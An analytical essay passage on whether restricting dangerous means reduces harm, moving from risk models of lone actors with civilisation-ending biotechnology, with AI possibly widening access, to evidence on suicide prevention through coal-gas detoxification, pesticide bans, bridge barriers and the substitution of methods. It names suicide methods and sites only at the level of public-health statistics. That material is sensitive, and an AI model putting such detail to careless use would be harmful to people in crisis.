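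Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate against the most destructive technologies, even if the police caught every attacker. Restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats but is useless if the ingredients are already everywhere, and censorship can only delay the danger. That leaves policing intense enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, with global governance to ensure that no country opts out. As an illustration, he describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, which sends continuous video and sound for AI to analyse. It would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots stay in power, and does not judge whether it would be worthwhile overall.

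So this argument about undeterrable individuals leads mainly to surveillance, not to means restriction. But Bostrom also recommends some partial restrictions, such as background checks in certain laboratories. Another is a form of managed access, in which a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine.

### How long could a civilisation last?

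The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned similar reasoning into a model, partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The model has two quantities: E, the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is

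(1 − P)^(E × y)

and its median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. When P is small, this is the same calculation as before. P combines the share who want to attack with the share who are undeterred, and it also includes accidents. Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds.

If a million people could end civilization and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, civilization's median lifetime would be about 700 years, with a 1% chance of ending within ten. If the number of able people grew by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would fall to about 190.

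To gauge how large E might become, Sotos counted the author names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. There were about 1.56 million, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. Sotos concludes that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. But this depends on someone discovering a technique that would let such researchers end civilisation, and on defences failing to keep up. The count measures how many people might be able to use such a technique and is not evidence that one exists.

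Sotos also describes a special case in which one person acquires the ability in order to use it. That person's P is then 1 and the civilisation's expected lifetime is zero, however peaceful everyone else is. An average P can therefore be badly misleading if ability and intent are correlated.

### Who would want to?

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everybody has access to world-ending weapons, but everybody is peaceful. In the other, only a quarter of people have access to a single such weapon, but they are all psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, so the risk depends on whether people would use such weapons as well as on how many have access.

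In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" that killed everyone. Such a person would have to be willing to die and also want everyone else to die. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and so need people left in it. The remaining candidates include apocalyptic believers, some environmental extremists and people with private grievances, such as school shooters. Torres thinks this last group may be the largest, and that the two Columbine attackers would plausibly have pressed the button. That is speculative, and many mass shooters attack a workplace or school they hold a grudge against, which is very different from wanting to kill everyone.

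Accidents could matter more than deliberate attacks. Torres calculates that if 500 people had such a button and each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, civilisation would have a 99% chance of collapsing within the decade. Keeping the button away from people would prevent both accidents and attacks, whereas punishment does little to deter accidents.

### Do ability and intent coincide?

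The formula assumes that intent is equally common among people with and without an ability, which may be wrong. Acquiring a difficult skill usually takes years of steady work with teachers and colleagues, and someone consumed by a grievance may be less likely to finish. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with scientists from more than 30 institutes, most of whom rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years, yet the only large-scale misuse of research had been the anthrax letters of 2001.

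This record suggests that few skilled people want to cause mass harm, but it cannot show that the share is low enough to keep attempts rare if many more people gain the ability. Suppose 90,000 people had been able to carry out an attack for 20 years and none had tried. By the usual statistical standard, that would be consistent with any rate from zero to 1.7 attempts per million able people per year. At the top of that range, 100 million able people would make about 170 attempts a year.

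*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone actor, using a model much like the formula above. It assumes that intent is most common among the most skilled. Each year, about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a pathogen for an attack, compared with 0.03 per million people with a science or engineering degree and 0.01 per million others. (In the illustrative example, w × u is also 0.01 per million.) This assumption is the opposite of the objection, and it is plausible if people tend to consider attacks they think they could manage. In that case w is not fixed, and spreading an ability may also spread the wish to use it.

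Righetti's main scenario assumes that a future AI system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen, and also helps with planning. The number of people able to make one rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These results are far less alarming than Sotos's, but not negligible. They are also very uncertain, because the 90% range for the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, and Righetti rates the available evidence on intent as "low".

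Another objection is that most people who say they want to do harm never act. According to *What is malevolence?*, more than 16% of over 37,000 survey respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer". That figure is far too high to use for w. Many people who start planning an attack also give up. Righetti estimates from case studies, surveys and data on other terrorist plots that 32% of those who put in a month's effort would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year.

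These figures make the danger look smaller today but suggest how it could grow. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many plotters would last long enough to finish, and the patience that Amodei's disturbed loner may lack would matter less.

Groups that sought mass death have mostly failed. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) find that terrorists' ambition to cause existential harm has far exceeded their capability. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few. Aum Shinrikyo sought biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

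But these failures are evidence of a low s, not a low w. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mainly to technical limits, and holds that many people would be motivated if the technology were widely available. If so, past failures offer little reassurance once those limits weaken. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that someone who needs a group has to find several people who share an extreme ideology, which reduces the number who could carry out an attack. Someone who can act alone doesn't face that constraint.

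Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a series of steps. They find that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. Suppose there are 100 weak actors for every powerful one, and that a weak actor has a 50% chance of completing each step while a powerful one has a 95% chance. With ten steps, the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.6 from the powerful actor and about 0.1 from all 100 weak actors together. With two steps, it is about 0.9 from the powerful actor and 25 from the weak actors.

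Intent might still be so rare that it hardly matters. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that, among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. Their argument is convincing, but a handful is far fewer than Bostrom's one in a million. If five such people existed and 100 million people acquired the ability at random, the chance that any of the five was among them would be only about 6%.

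Uncertainty about intent also lowers the probabilities in the table. Suppose w is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average w is still one in a million, and 100 million able people would still produce an average of five attacks in ten years. But the chance of at least one attack falls from 99% to about 50%, because there would be no attacks if w is zero.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In a reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson says he has seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking, and warns against basing policy on extreme cases. He wrote before today's AI systems existed, so the reply is not evidence about them, but it is fair to ask anyone who claims that N is rising for such data. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction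 to AI and Biotech*, also warn that the focus on a lone virus terrorist leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### What restriction would have to achieve

If some able people are willing to attack, deterrence alone is not enough once the ability is widespread and each attack can do great harm. This does not mean restriction would succeed. The formula multiplies the number of able people by the share who are undeterred, so cutting either one fiftyfold reduces the risk equally. In the last row of the table, either cut would lower the annual chance of an attack to 1%. The case for restriction therefore depends on the number of able people being easier to cut than the share who are undeterred.

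Righetti's figures suggest the most that restricting access could achieve. If all 220 million people in the three groups were able to carry out an attack, about 2.6 of them would try each year at Righetti's current rates of intent. If only the 150,000 biologists with doctorates were able, the figure would be about 0.05, or 98% lower, even though Righetti assumes that they are the most inclined to try. But if one in ten of the excluded people gained the ability another way, the reduction would be 88%, and in the world of easy nukes there would be almost no reduction. The formula also covers only one kind of attack at a time, so it doesn't account for people who may try another kind because they cannot carry out the first.

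## Do fewer people die when a lethal method becomes harder to get?

In Britain, Sri Lanka, South Korea and elsewhere, a widely used method of suicide became scarce or much less dangerous within a few years, and officials recorded deaths before and afterwards. Estimating how many people would have died if nothing had changed is difficult.

### How researchers test a restriction

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, because chance would decide which areas got the restriction. Such trials are rare. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, a review of research on suicide and homicide, explains that researchers usually cannot impose a change on some states and withhold it from others, so they study changes that happen for other reasons. Trials would also have to be very large. If 20 people per 100,000 die by suicide each year, about ten people would die annually in each half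 of a trial with 50,000 people per half, and a restriction that prevented a fifth of the deaths in one half would save two people a year.

The simplest way to test a restriction is to compare death rates before and after it. Suppose a method kills 100 people in one year and 70 three years later, with a ban in between. If deaths by this method had already been falling by five a year, they would have reached 85 anyway, so the ban explains at most 15 of the 30 fewer deaths. A government may also act after an unusually bad year, and deaths often fall after such a year whatever the government does.

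An interrupted time series deals with the earlier trend directly. Researchers collect many months or years of data on both sides of the restriction and fit a line such as

deaths = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − t₀)

where t is time, t₀ is the date of the restriction, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is any sudden drop, and d is any change in slope. Extending the old trend past t₀ gives an estimate of deaths without the restriction, and the gap between this estimate and the real count is the estimated effect. This design can still mistake a coincidence for an effect, for example if hospitals began treating poisoning better in the same year. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued, which becomes less plausible with every year that passes.

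A third approach is to subtract the change in a comparison area that had no restriction. This works only if suicide rates in the two areas would otherwise have changed in the same way. *Suicide and Deliberate Self-Harm* (Wells, 1981) describes a case in which the result depended on the choice of comparison towns. A 1968 study found that suicide fell by 6% in 15 towns with a branch of the Samaritans, a British charity that listens to people in distress, and rose in similar towns without one. Nine years later, other researchers matched the same 15 towns with different comparison towns and found no significant difference. Displacement can also mislead, because deaths that move from the restricted area to the comparison area make the restriction look more effective without anyone being saved.

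All these designs depend on how officials classify deaths. If coroners started recording some suicides as accidents, suicides by a method could seem to fall when they had not. Researchers can try to adjust for unemployment, divorce and other influences, but Lester warns that adding enough of these variables can often make any effect disappear, and that there are no clear guidelines about which ones to include.

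### The removal of toxic gas from British homes

In the early 20th century, British homes used gas made from coal, which is highly poisonous, for lighting, heating and cooking. According to Wells, suicides by domestic gas in England and Wales rose from 5 to 67 per million men between 1912 and 1958, and from 2 to 51 per million women. The industry then made more of its gas from oil and, from 1958, brought in natural gas, which is almost free of the poison. It did not make these changes to prevent suicide, so their timing did not depend on the suicide rate.

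Between 1963 and 1970 the suicide rate in England and Wales fell from 121 to 80 per million. Wells calculates that this meant 6,700 fewer deaths than if the 1963 rate had continued. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

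In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in both sexes and every age group as the gas became less toxic. Suicides by other methods generally increased. Wells adds that the suicide rate excluding gas deaths rose slightly between 1963 and 1970, so the fall in the total rate came entirely from gas suicides.

The size of the fall depends on the years compared. Lester gives Clarke and Mayhew's counts for a longer period, from 1958 to 1977. Gas suicides fell from 2,637 to eight, while total suicides fell by 26%, from 5,298 to 3,944. That is still a large reduction, but in number of deaths it is only about half the fall in gas suicides.

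Many other things also changed in Britain in the 1960s. Family doctors wrote 5.8 million prescriptions for antidepressants in 1970, up from 2.4 million in 1963. The Samaritans had 12,000 new clients in 1964 and more than 156,000 in 1972. Ambulance crews got better at resuscitation, and doctors were replacing an older class of sedatives with much safer ones.

Antidepressants and the Samaritans' listening service should help people whatever method they have in mind, yet suicides by methods other than gas did not fall overall. The Samaritans also kept growing after the steady decline in suicides ended in 1970. Better emergency care and safer sedatives probably saved some lives, but other countries had them too, and suicide rose in most of those countries. Safer sedatives are also a form of means restriction. Unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, which should have increased total suicides.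 Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicide by methods other than gas rose and fell closely with unemployment between 1955 and 1980.

The sociologist Christopher Bagley, who had carried out the first Samaritans study, objected in *Suicide Prevention*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, that two similar curves on a graph do not prove a cause. If people were still attempting suicide with gas but surviving, hospitals should have seen more such cases. But at one hospital in the south of England, the share of attempted suicides that involved gas fell from 12.1% in 1960 to 4.8% in 1970.

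This was a good test to propose, but the number of attempts involving gas can rise even as their share of all attempts falls. Wells's figures show that hospital cases of poisoning in England and Wales more than tripled between 1961 and 1970. If attempted suicides at Bagley's hospital grew at the same pace, the number involving gas would have risen by about 30%.

### Other countries that removed toxic gas

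Wells reports that the suicide rate in England and Wales fell by 34% between 1961–63 and 1972–74, while it rose in 15 of 18 European countries. Wells treats the change in the gas supply as unique to England and Wales, but several of the other countries made the same change, which weakens the comparison. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries for which they could calculate the change, but according to the rates in their review, total suicides often did not.

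| Place | Period | Gas as a share of all suicides at the start | Change in total suicide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 1962 to 1975 | 46% | −10% |
| England and Wales | 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −33% |
| Northern Ireland | 1964 to 1988 | 38% | +79% |
| Netherlands | 1962 to 1973 | 21% | +31% |
| Switzerland | 1954 to 1965 | 16% | −18% |
| Australia | 1960 to 1970 | 13% | +17% |
| West Germany | 1963 to 1976 | 12% | +12% |
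| Japan | 1969 to 1982 | 8% | +20% |
| United States | 1950 to 1970 | 6% | +2% |
| Belgium | 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | +34% |

The rows near the bottom are weak evidence either way. In Belgium, removing the gas could not have cut the total by more than 4%, and ordinary changes in the suicide rate easily hide an effect of that size. Scotland and Northern Ireland are harder to explain, because gas had been about as common a method there as in England. Northern Ireland's total fell until 1973 and then rose during a period of civil conflict, but Scotland's fell by only a tenth over 13 years.

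Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that suicides by other methods happened to be rising at the same time in Scotland and the Netherlands, which masked the benefit. This is plausible, but a masked benefit is hard to demonstrate. Wells also describes early Dutch findings that suicide rose as much in provinces that had finished converting to natural gas as in those that had not. Kreitman replied that gas had never been a popular method in the Netherlands, although by Lim and colleagues' figures it accounted for about a fifth of Dutch suicides in 1962.

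The arrival of gas is a useful check on the effect of its removal. *Suicide epidemics*, a study of new suicide methods, reports that gas suicides among men in England and Wales rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935. If gas had simply replaced other methods, suicides by those methods should have fallen by about 7.4 per 100,000. They fell by 0.9, and the total rate rose from 22.1 to 28.6. The Depression began during these years, but on its own it should have increased suicides by other methods too.

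Together, these findings are good evidence that the British gas change saved thousands of lives, but weaker evidence that removing a common method always visibly reduces total suicides.

### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka and South Korea

In 1995 Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and about four in five suicides there were self-poisonings, mostly with pesticides. The government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages, starting in 1984. It banned the rest of the most hazardous class in 1995 and another product in 1998, then withdrew three more between 2008 and 2011.

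*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) tracked the results in police records. Deaths by self-poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12, while suicides by the main alternative method rose by far less. In Lim and colleagues' review, the total suicide rate fell from 52.9 per 100,000 in 1995 to 23.5 in 2005. It fell again after the last round of bans, from 18.3 in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015.

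The bans cannot explain the whole decline in suicide. Knipe and colleagues found that suicide began falling in the early 1980s among people aged 17 to 25 and in the late 1980s among those aged 26 to 35, well before the 1995 ban. An earlier analysis found no sign that unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce or the civil war accounted for the decline, but it could not rule out unmeasured causes.

Hospital records help to distinguish the effect of the bans from that of a general improvement in people's lives. Between 2004 and 2010, admissions for poisoning rose from 328 to 463 per 100,000 men. Over the same period, deaths per 100 men admitted with pesticide poisoning fell from 9.7 to 4.6, and the figure for women also halved. We would expect both trends if the bans worked and distress did not decline. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes a similar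 pattern in Western Samoa, where suicides rose after a pesticide arrived and fell after a ban, but suicide attempts did not follow the same course.

Estimates of the lives saved in Sri Lanka vary widely. Lim and colleagues cite 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. Health Policy Watch reports a World Health Organization estimate of 93,000 lives saved between 1995 and 2015. The second covers a longer period, but any such estimate also depends on an assumption about how many people would have died without the bans.

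South Korea restricted sales of its deadliest pesticide in November 2011 and banned it in October 2012, mainly because of concerns about its other health effects. It also banned several other toxic products in December 2011. Pesticide suicides fell from 5.26 per 100,000 in 2011 to 2.67 in 2013, and total suicides fell from 34.9 to 30.3. The fall in pesticide suicides accounts for only a little over half of the total drop, so something else must also have reduced suicides. Suicide rates were also unusually high in the years before the ban, after a financial crisis and several celebrity suicides.

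*Trends in pesticide suicide in South Korea, 1983–2014* also reports that pesticide suicides were already falling from 2004 to 2011, particularly in cities. A simple before-and-after comparison would count some of that decline as an effect of the ban.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, tried to allow for the earlier trend with an interrupted time series from 2004 to 2023. Pesticide suicides averaged 244 a month before the restriction and 81 afterwards, a fall of 67%. After adjusting for the trend, they estimated a reduction of 48%, or about 10,800 deaths. They found no sudden drop, but the decline became steeper over the first three years, which fits old stocks being used up gradually.

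The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from a 5% increase to a 72% reduction, although an alternative model based only on data from before the restriction gave a range containing only reductions. More troubling, total suicides did not fall. They averaged 1,120 a month before the restriction and 1,121 afterwards, so deaths by other methods rose by about as much as pesticide deaths fell.

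Kim and colleagues argue that people were not switching methods, partly because suicides by one of the main alternatives had begun rising in 2008, more than three years before the ban. If they are right, total suicides would have been higher without the ban. But this is an inference, and the death counts alone do not show that fewer South Koreans died by suicide.

### How good is the evidence overall?

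In their overview of reviews, Steeg and colleagues report that higher-quality studies of pesticide bans, meaning those that accounted for earlier trends, found falls of 28–61% in pesticide suicides and 7–45% in total suicides. These ranges come from *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine studies from six Asian countries. Six of the nine accounted for earlier trends in pesticide suicides, but only three of those six reported a fall in total suicides.

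The ranges are less precise than they look. The 28% figure is a yearly rate of decline in South Korea, which adds up to a much larger decline over several years. The 61% and 45% figures come from China and describe the whole change from 2006 to 2018, not only the part the bans caused. In highly urbanised parts of China, pesticide suicide was already declining, and the bans did not speed up the decline. In less urbanised areas it had been rising, and the trend reversed after two of the three rounds of bans.

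The 7% figure comes from Taiwan and compares actual deaths with the number expected from earlier trends. The banned product had caused about 5% of Taiwan's suicides, so the ban would probably have prevented no more than that, even if it had worked perfectly and nobody had switched to another method. The rest of the 7% must have had another cause. An earlier Taiwanese analysis, which ended in 2019, found no change in total suicides. After regional bans in the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48% but total suicides rose by 3%. Only one of the nine studies had a low risk of bias on every criterion.

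Barriers at bridges, cliffs and similar places show the largest effects. In the best review, which pooled 12 studies, deaths at the protected sites fell by 91%, with a 95% range of 73% to 97%. The review rated this evidence as low quality because all of it was observational. The ten reviews of barriers drew on only 22 studies between them, so they agree partly because they share studies. Most of these studies count deaths at a particular site rather than across the population. Platform doors also reduced deaths at railway stations, and full-height doors did better than half-height ones, but there were few studies.

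Results for medicines are mixed. In 1998 Britain limited the number of tablets in a pack of common painkillers. Hospital admissions for self-poisoning then fell by 11–31% in five of six studies, but the evidence on deaths was less consistent. Lim and colleagues calculate that suicides by one of these painkillers fell by 40%, but *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) cites research showing that deaths from other medicines were falling too. It also cites a review that concluded the limits had not reduced deaths. Restricting some antidepressants for people under 20 had no detectable effect on suicide or on hospital treatment for self-harm.

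Steeg and colleagues found small effects for firearm restrictions and serious weaknesses in the studies. One American review judged the evidence too limited to say whether gun laws affected suicide. Among young people, firearm suicides fell in five of six studies but total suicides did not, perhaps because few young people in those countries used firearms. Steeg and colleagues suggest that poor data on gun ownership, and households that own several guns, may partly explain the weak results. The one review of restrictions on roads found no studies to include.

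Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low", which means that each had at least two critical weaknesses. Usually, these reviews had no plan registered in advance and did not explain why each rejected study was excluded. Some of the reviews predate the register for such plans. These weaknesses make it harder to rule out selective reporting, but they don't show that a review reached the wrong conclusion. A good rating doesn't show that the studies in a review are sound either, and Steeg and colleagues did not assess the individual studies. Only four of the 62 studies in Lim and colleagues' review used an interrupted time series.

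### Bans and partial controls

Governments have often tried to keep a dangerous product available to people who need it by licensing buyers. In 1972 Britain began to require an occupational licence to buy one concentrated pesticide. Suicides with it rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced a similar rule in 1975, and deaths rose from seven in 1974 to 13 in 1976. These numbers are small, and they don't show how many people would have died without the licences. In Finland, suicides with a pesticide licensed in 1960 fell from 1.71 to 0.32 per 100,000 by 1973, although the total suicide rate did not fall. Across all the studies, Lim and colleagues found that bans preceded a fall in pesticide suicides more often than licences did.

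The pesticide industry has promoted safe storage as a way to prevent these deaths. Researchers were able to test it more rigorously, in a randomised trial, because they could provide secure storage to some Sri Lankan villages and not others. The storage had no effect on rates of self-poisoning or suicide, Gizmodo Australia reports.

A likely reason is that partial controls leave pesticides close to many of the people at risk. Sarchiapone and colleagues report that three-quarters of people who took pesticides with suicidal intent used products from the home or nearby. Farmers with a licence can still buy them, and a locked container may do little to stop someone who has the key at home.

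Managed access to AI is more like a licence than a ban, so these results are a reason for caution. But the comparison is imperfect, because an AI service can refuse a particular request or withdraw access later, while a shop has no control over a pesticide once it has sold it.

Medicines and car exhaust show the same difference between complete and partial measures. England and Wales withdrew one prescription painkiller between 2005 and 2007, and suicides with it fell by 96%, much more than pack limits achieved. Only new cars had devices that clean exhaust gas, so older cars with more dangerous exhaust stayed on the road for years. Exhaust suicides fell in five countries but rose in Australia. They doubled in Japan, where the rules left the exhaust lethal while car ownership was growing.

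A complete ban on a pesticide does not always produce a measurable fall in suicides. The Greek island of Crete had 37 suicides in the year before two pesticides were withdrawn and the same number five years later. Pesticide suicides there were so rare that this comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

Lim and colleagues conclude that restriction did the most good when the method was both common and highly lethal. This is partly because removing a method that causes 40% of deaths can cut the total by up to 40%, but if a method causes 4%, even complete success is hard to detect in the total.

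## How many people switch to another method, and why do many not?

A restriction that stops most suicides by one method may still save few lives if the people it stops switch to another method that is equally lethal. The net effect depends on how many attempts the restriction blocks, how many of the people blocked switch methods, and how lethal the new method is.

### The arithmetic of substitution

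Suppose people make A attempts a year with a method that kills a share f of those who use it. Without a restriction, A × f of them die. A restriction blocks a share r of the attempts, so the remaining attempts cause (1 − r) × A × f deaths. A share s of the people it blocks switch to another method. If that method is k times as lethal as the old one, the switchers add r × s × k × A × f deaths. Subtracting both from the original number of deaths, and dividing by that number, gives

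share of deaths averted = r × (1 − s × k)

If 100 people attempt suicide with a method that kills half of its users, 50 die. If a restriction blocks 80 of those attempts, the other 20 cause ten deaths. Half of the 80 people who were blocked switch to a method that kills 10% of its users, which adds four deaths. The total falls from 50 to 14. With r at 0.8, s at 0.5 and k at 0.2 (10% divided by 50%), the formula gives a reduction of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or 72%.

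If all 80 people had switched, eight of them would have died and the total would have been 18. So a restriction can save many lives even if everyone finds another method. It fails when s and k are both high. If everyone switches to an equally lethal method, the restriction saves nobody. If 80% of those 80 people switch to a method one and a half times as lethal, deaths rise from 50 to 58.

The formula also covers displacement, where people use the same method at a different place. In that case k is close to 1, so a barrier at one bridge saves lives only if many people do not go to another site.

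Death records don't show how many people tried to use a method and couldn't, so researchers can rarely measure s and k separately. They can estimate the product, s × k, which is the number of extra deaths by other methods as a share of the fall in deaths by the restricted method.

### How much switching have researchers measured?

One of the more direct estimates comes from Switzerland, where an army reform in 2003 made firearms less available. *Change in suicide rates in Switzerland before and after firearm restriction* used an interrupted time series and estimated that suicides by other methods offset 22% of the fall in firearm suicides. That puts s × k at 0.22, which could mean that 22% of the people affected switched to an equally lethal method, or that 44% switched to a method half as lethal.

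The domestic gas data look less favourable. Lim and colleagues could calculate changes for 13 countries. After the gas became less toxic, suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. In England and Wales, total suicides fell by only about half as much as gas suicides between 1958 and 1977. If switching explained the whole difference, s × k was nearly 0.5.

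But switching cannot explain all of these increases. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by 34 per million. Even if every Dutch person who would have used gas had switched to something equally lethal, this would have added only 13.6 per million. In Japan the rise was seven times as large as the fall. Other causes must have contributed, and Lim and colleagues point out that toxic medicines and cars were becoming more common at the time.

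Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions on poisons to see whether larger falls in suicides by the restricted poison went with larger rises in suicides by other methods. A slope of −1 in the line they fitted would mean that the two cancelled out. They found a slope of −0.06 (95% range −0.25 to 0.14) and concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the line, as they describe it, predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, which varied for many unrelated reasons. Such variation flattens the slope, so it could be close to zero even if many people had switched.

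Some groups may switch more than others. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* cites a reanalysis of the British gas data in which a rise in drug overdose deaths among women and younger men partly offset the benefit. In Taiwan, the study found no compensating rise in suicides by other methods in any age group or either sex between 1983 and 1993, when poisoning suicides fell sharply. Suicides by other methods rose gradually after 1993, after the period the study covered, but unemployment was also rising in the 1990s, so switching isn't necessarily the cause. Knipe and colleagues think some Sri Lankans did switch after the pesticide bans, but only enough to offset at most a small part of the fall.

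South Korea is harder to judge because total suicides there were no lower after the pesticide ban. Suicides by the fastest-growing alternative method had been rising since 2008, but some people may still have switched to it because of the ban. Totals reported by Kim and colleagues imply that it caused at most about 80 deaths a month between 2008 and the ban, and about 160 a month afterwards. The ages of the people who died are better evidence against switching to this method. People aged 65 or over accounted for 55% of pesticide suicides but only 7% of suicides by the alternative, so few older people can have switched to it, though they may have switched to something else.

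Researchers have changed their minds about barriers at bridges and cliffs. Pirkis and colleagues found in a 2013 review, cited by Steeg and colleagues, that deaths fell by 86% at protected sites but rose by 44% at nearby ones, for a net fall of 28%. Together, these figures imply that the rise at nearby sites cancelled about 40% of the fall at protected ones. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence later pooled seven studies and estimated that deaths at other sites were 1.46 times their earlier level. The 95% range was 0.84 to 2.54, so the studies were compatible with anything from a modest fall to more than a doubling.

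*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled more studies and found much less displacement. Where a barrier was the only measure, deaths at nearby sites of the same type were 0.99 times their earlier level, with a 95% range of 0.72 to 1.38. According to the paper, the 44% rise came mainly from one study of a Canadian bridge, where longer follow-up by the same researchers found no increase. Deaths by the same method across all sites fell by 23%, which is hard to reconcile with large-scale displacement. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* reports a similar result across the Australian state of Victoria.

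It remains uncertain whether some people went to other sites instead. Deaths at sites of a different or unspecified type were 1.19 times their earlier level, with a range of 0.90 to 1.58. Too and colleagues could not adjust for population growth, which would make displacement look larger than it was. They found no clear change in suicides by other methods or in total suicides, but barriers affect too small a share of all suicides for an effect to show clearly in the total.

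These results suggest that s × k is usually well below 1, though not zero. They don't support a single figure that applies everywhere.

### Why do many people not switch?

One reason is that suicidal crises are often short. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (*The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, 2009) interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian psychiatric hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found a median of 30 minutes in India, though about a quarter of people took more than two hours. *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter project, cites a survey of people who had nearly died, in which 24% said they had acted less than five minutes after deciding to, and another 47% within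 an hour.

All these figures rely on memory, and people may play down or exaggerate what they did. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, reduced this problem by questioning 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts repeatedly over 42 days. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. But the estimates depended on how often they asked. Periods of severe suicidal desire seemed to last 9.5 hours when questions came hours apart, but 1.4 hours when they came every ten minutes. The study also measured thoughts, and most periods of suicidal thinking do not lead to an attempt.

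A short crisis leaves little time to switch. Suppose crises last two hours on average, and an ongoing crisis is equally likely to end at any moment. About 61% would continue past one hour, but only 5% past six. A restriction would therefore gain little from the shortness of crises if an alternative were within easy reach, but if finding one took half a day, most crises would end first. This is a simplification, because crises vary greatly between people and can return.

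Many people are also ambivalent about dying. In the Austrian study, 63 of the 82 patients had been in contact with someone between the first thought and the attempt. Sixteen of them had told that person they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had at least hinted at it. An obstacle may stop someone who partly wants to live, although these interviews cannot show how often that happens.

Another reason is that people often have only one method in mind. In *Stability in the choice of method*, Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues found that 63% of 130 patients had considered a single method throughout the crisis, while 27% used a different method from the one they first intended. People in crises of an hour or less were more likely to keep to their first choice. But these patients could mostly get what they had in mind, so the study does not show what they would have done if they couldn't. People also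 seem less attached to a method over the years than within one crisis, since fewer than half of those with several attempts had used the same method every time.

A method or place may have a personal or social meaning that the alternatives lack. Too and colleagues cite an Australian study in which over 70% of people who died at well-known sites lived more than five kilometres away. They suggest that people choose such places for their reputation or personal meaning, and may not know of other places they could use. *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (2010) distinguishes physical access to a method from its "cognitive availability", which media coverage can increase by giving technical information or sensational accounts. On this distinction, a person won't switch to an alternative that doesn't come to mind, even if it is easy to reach.

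Finally, switching takes effort. A person has to think of an alternative, get hold of it and prepare again, often while exhausted or intoxicated. Most people who took pesticides used what was already at home or nearby, which fits this explanation. But researchers have little direct evidence on how much effort makes someone give up.

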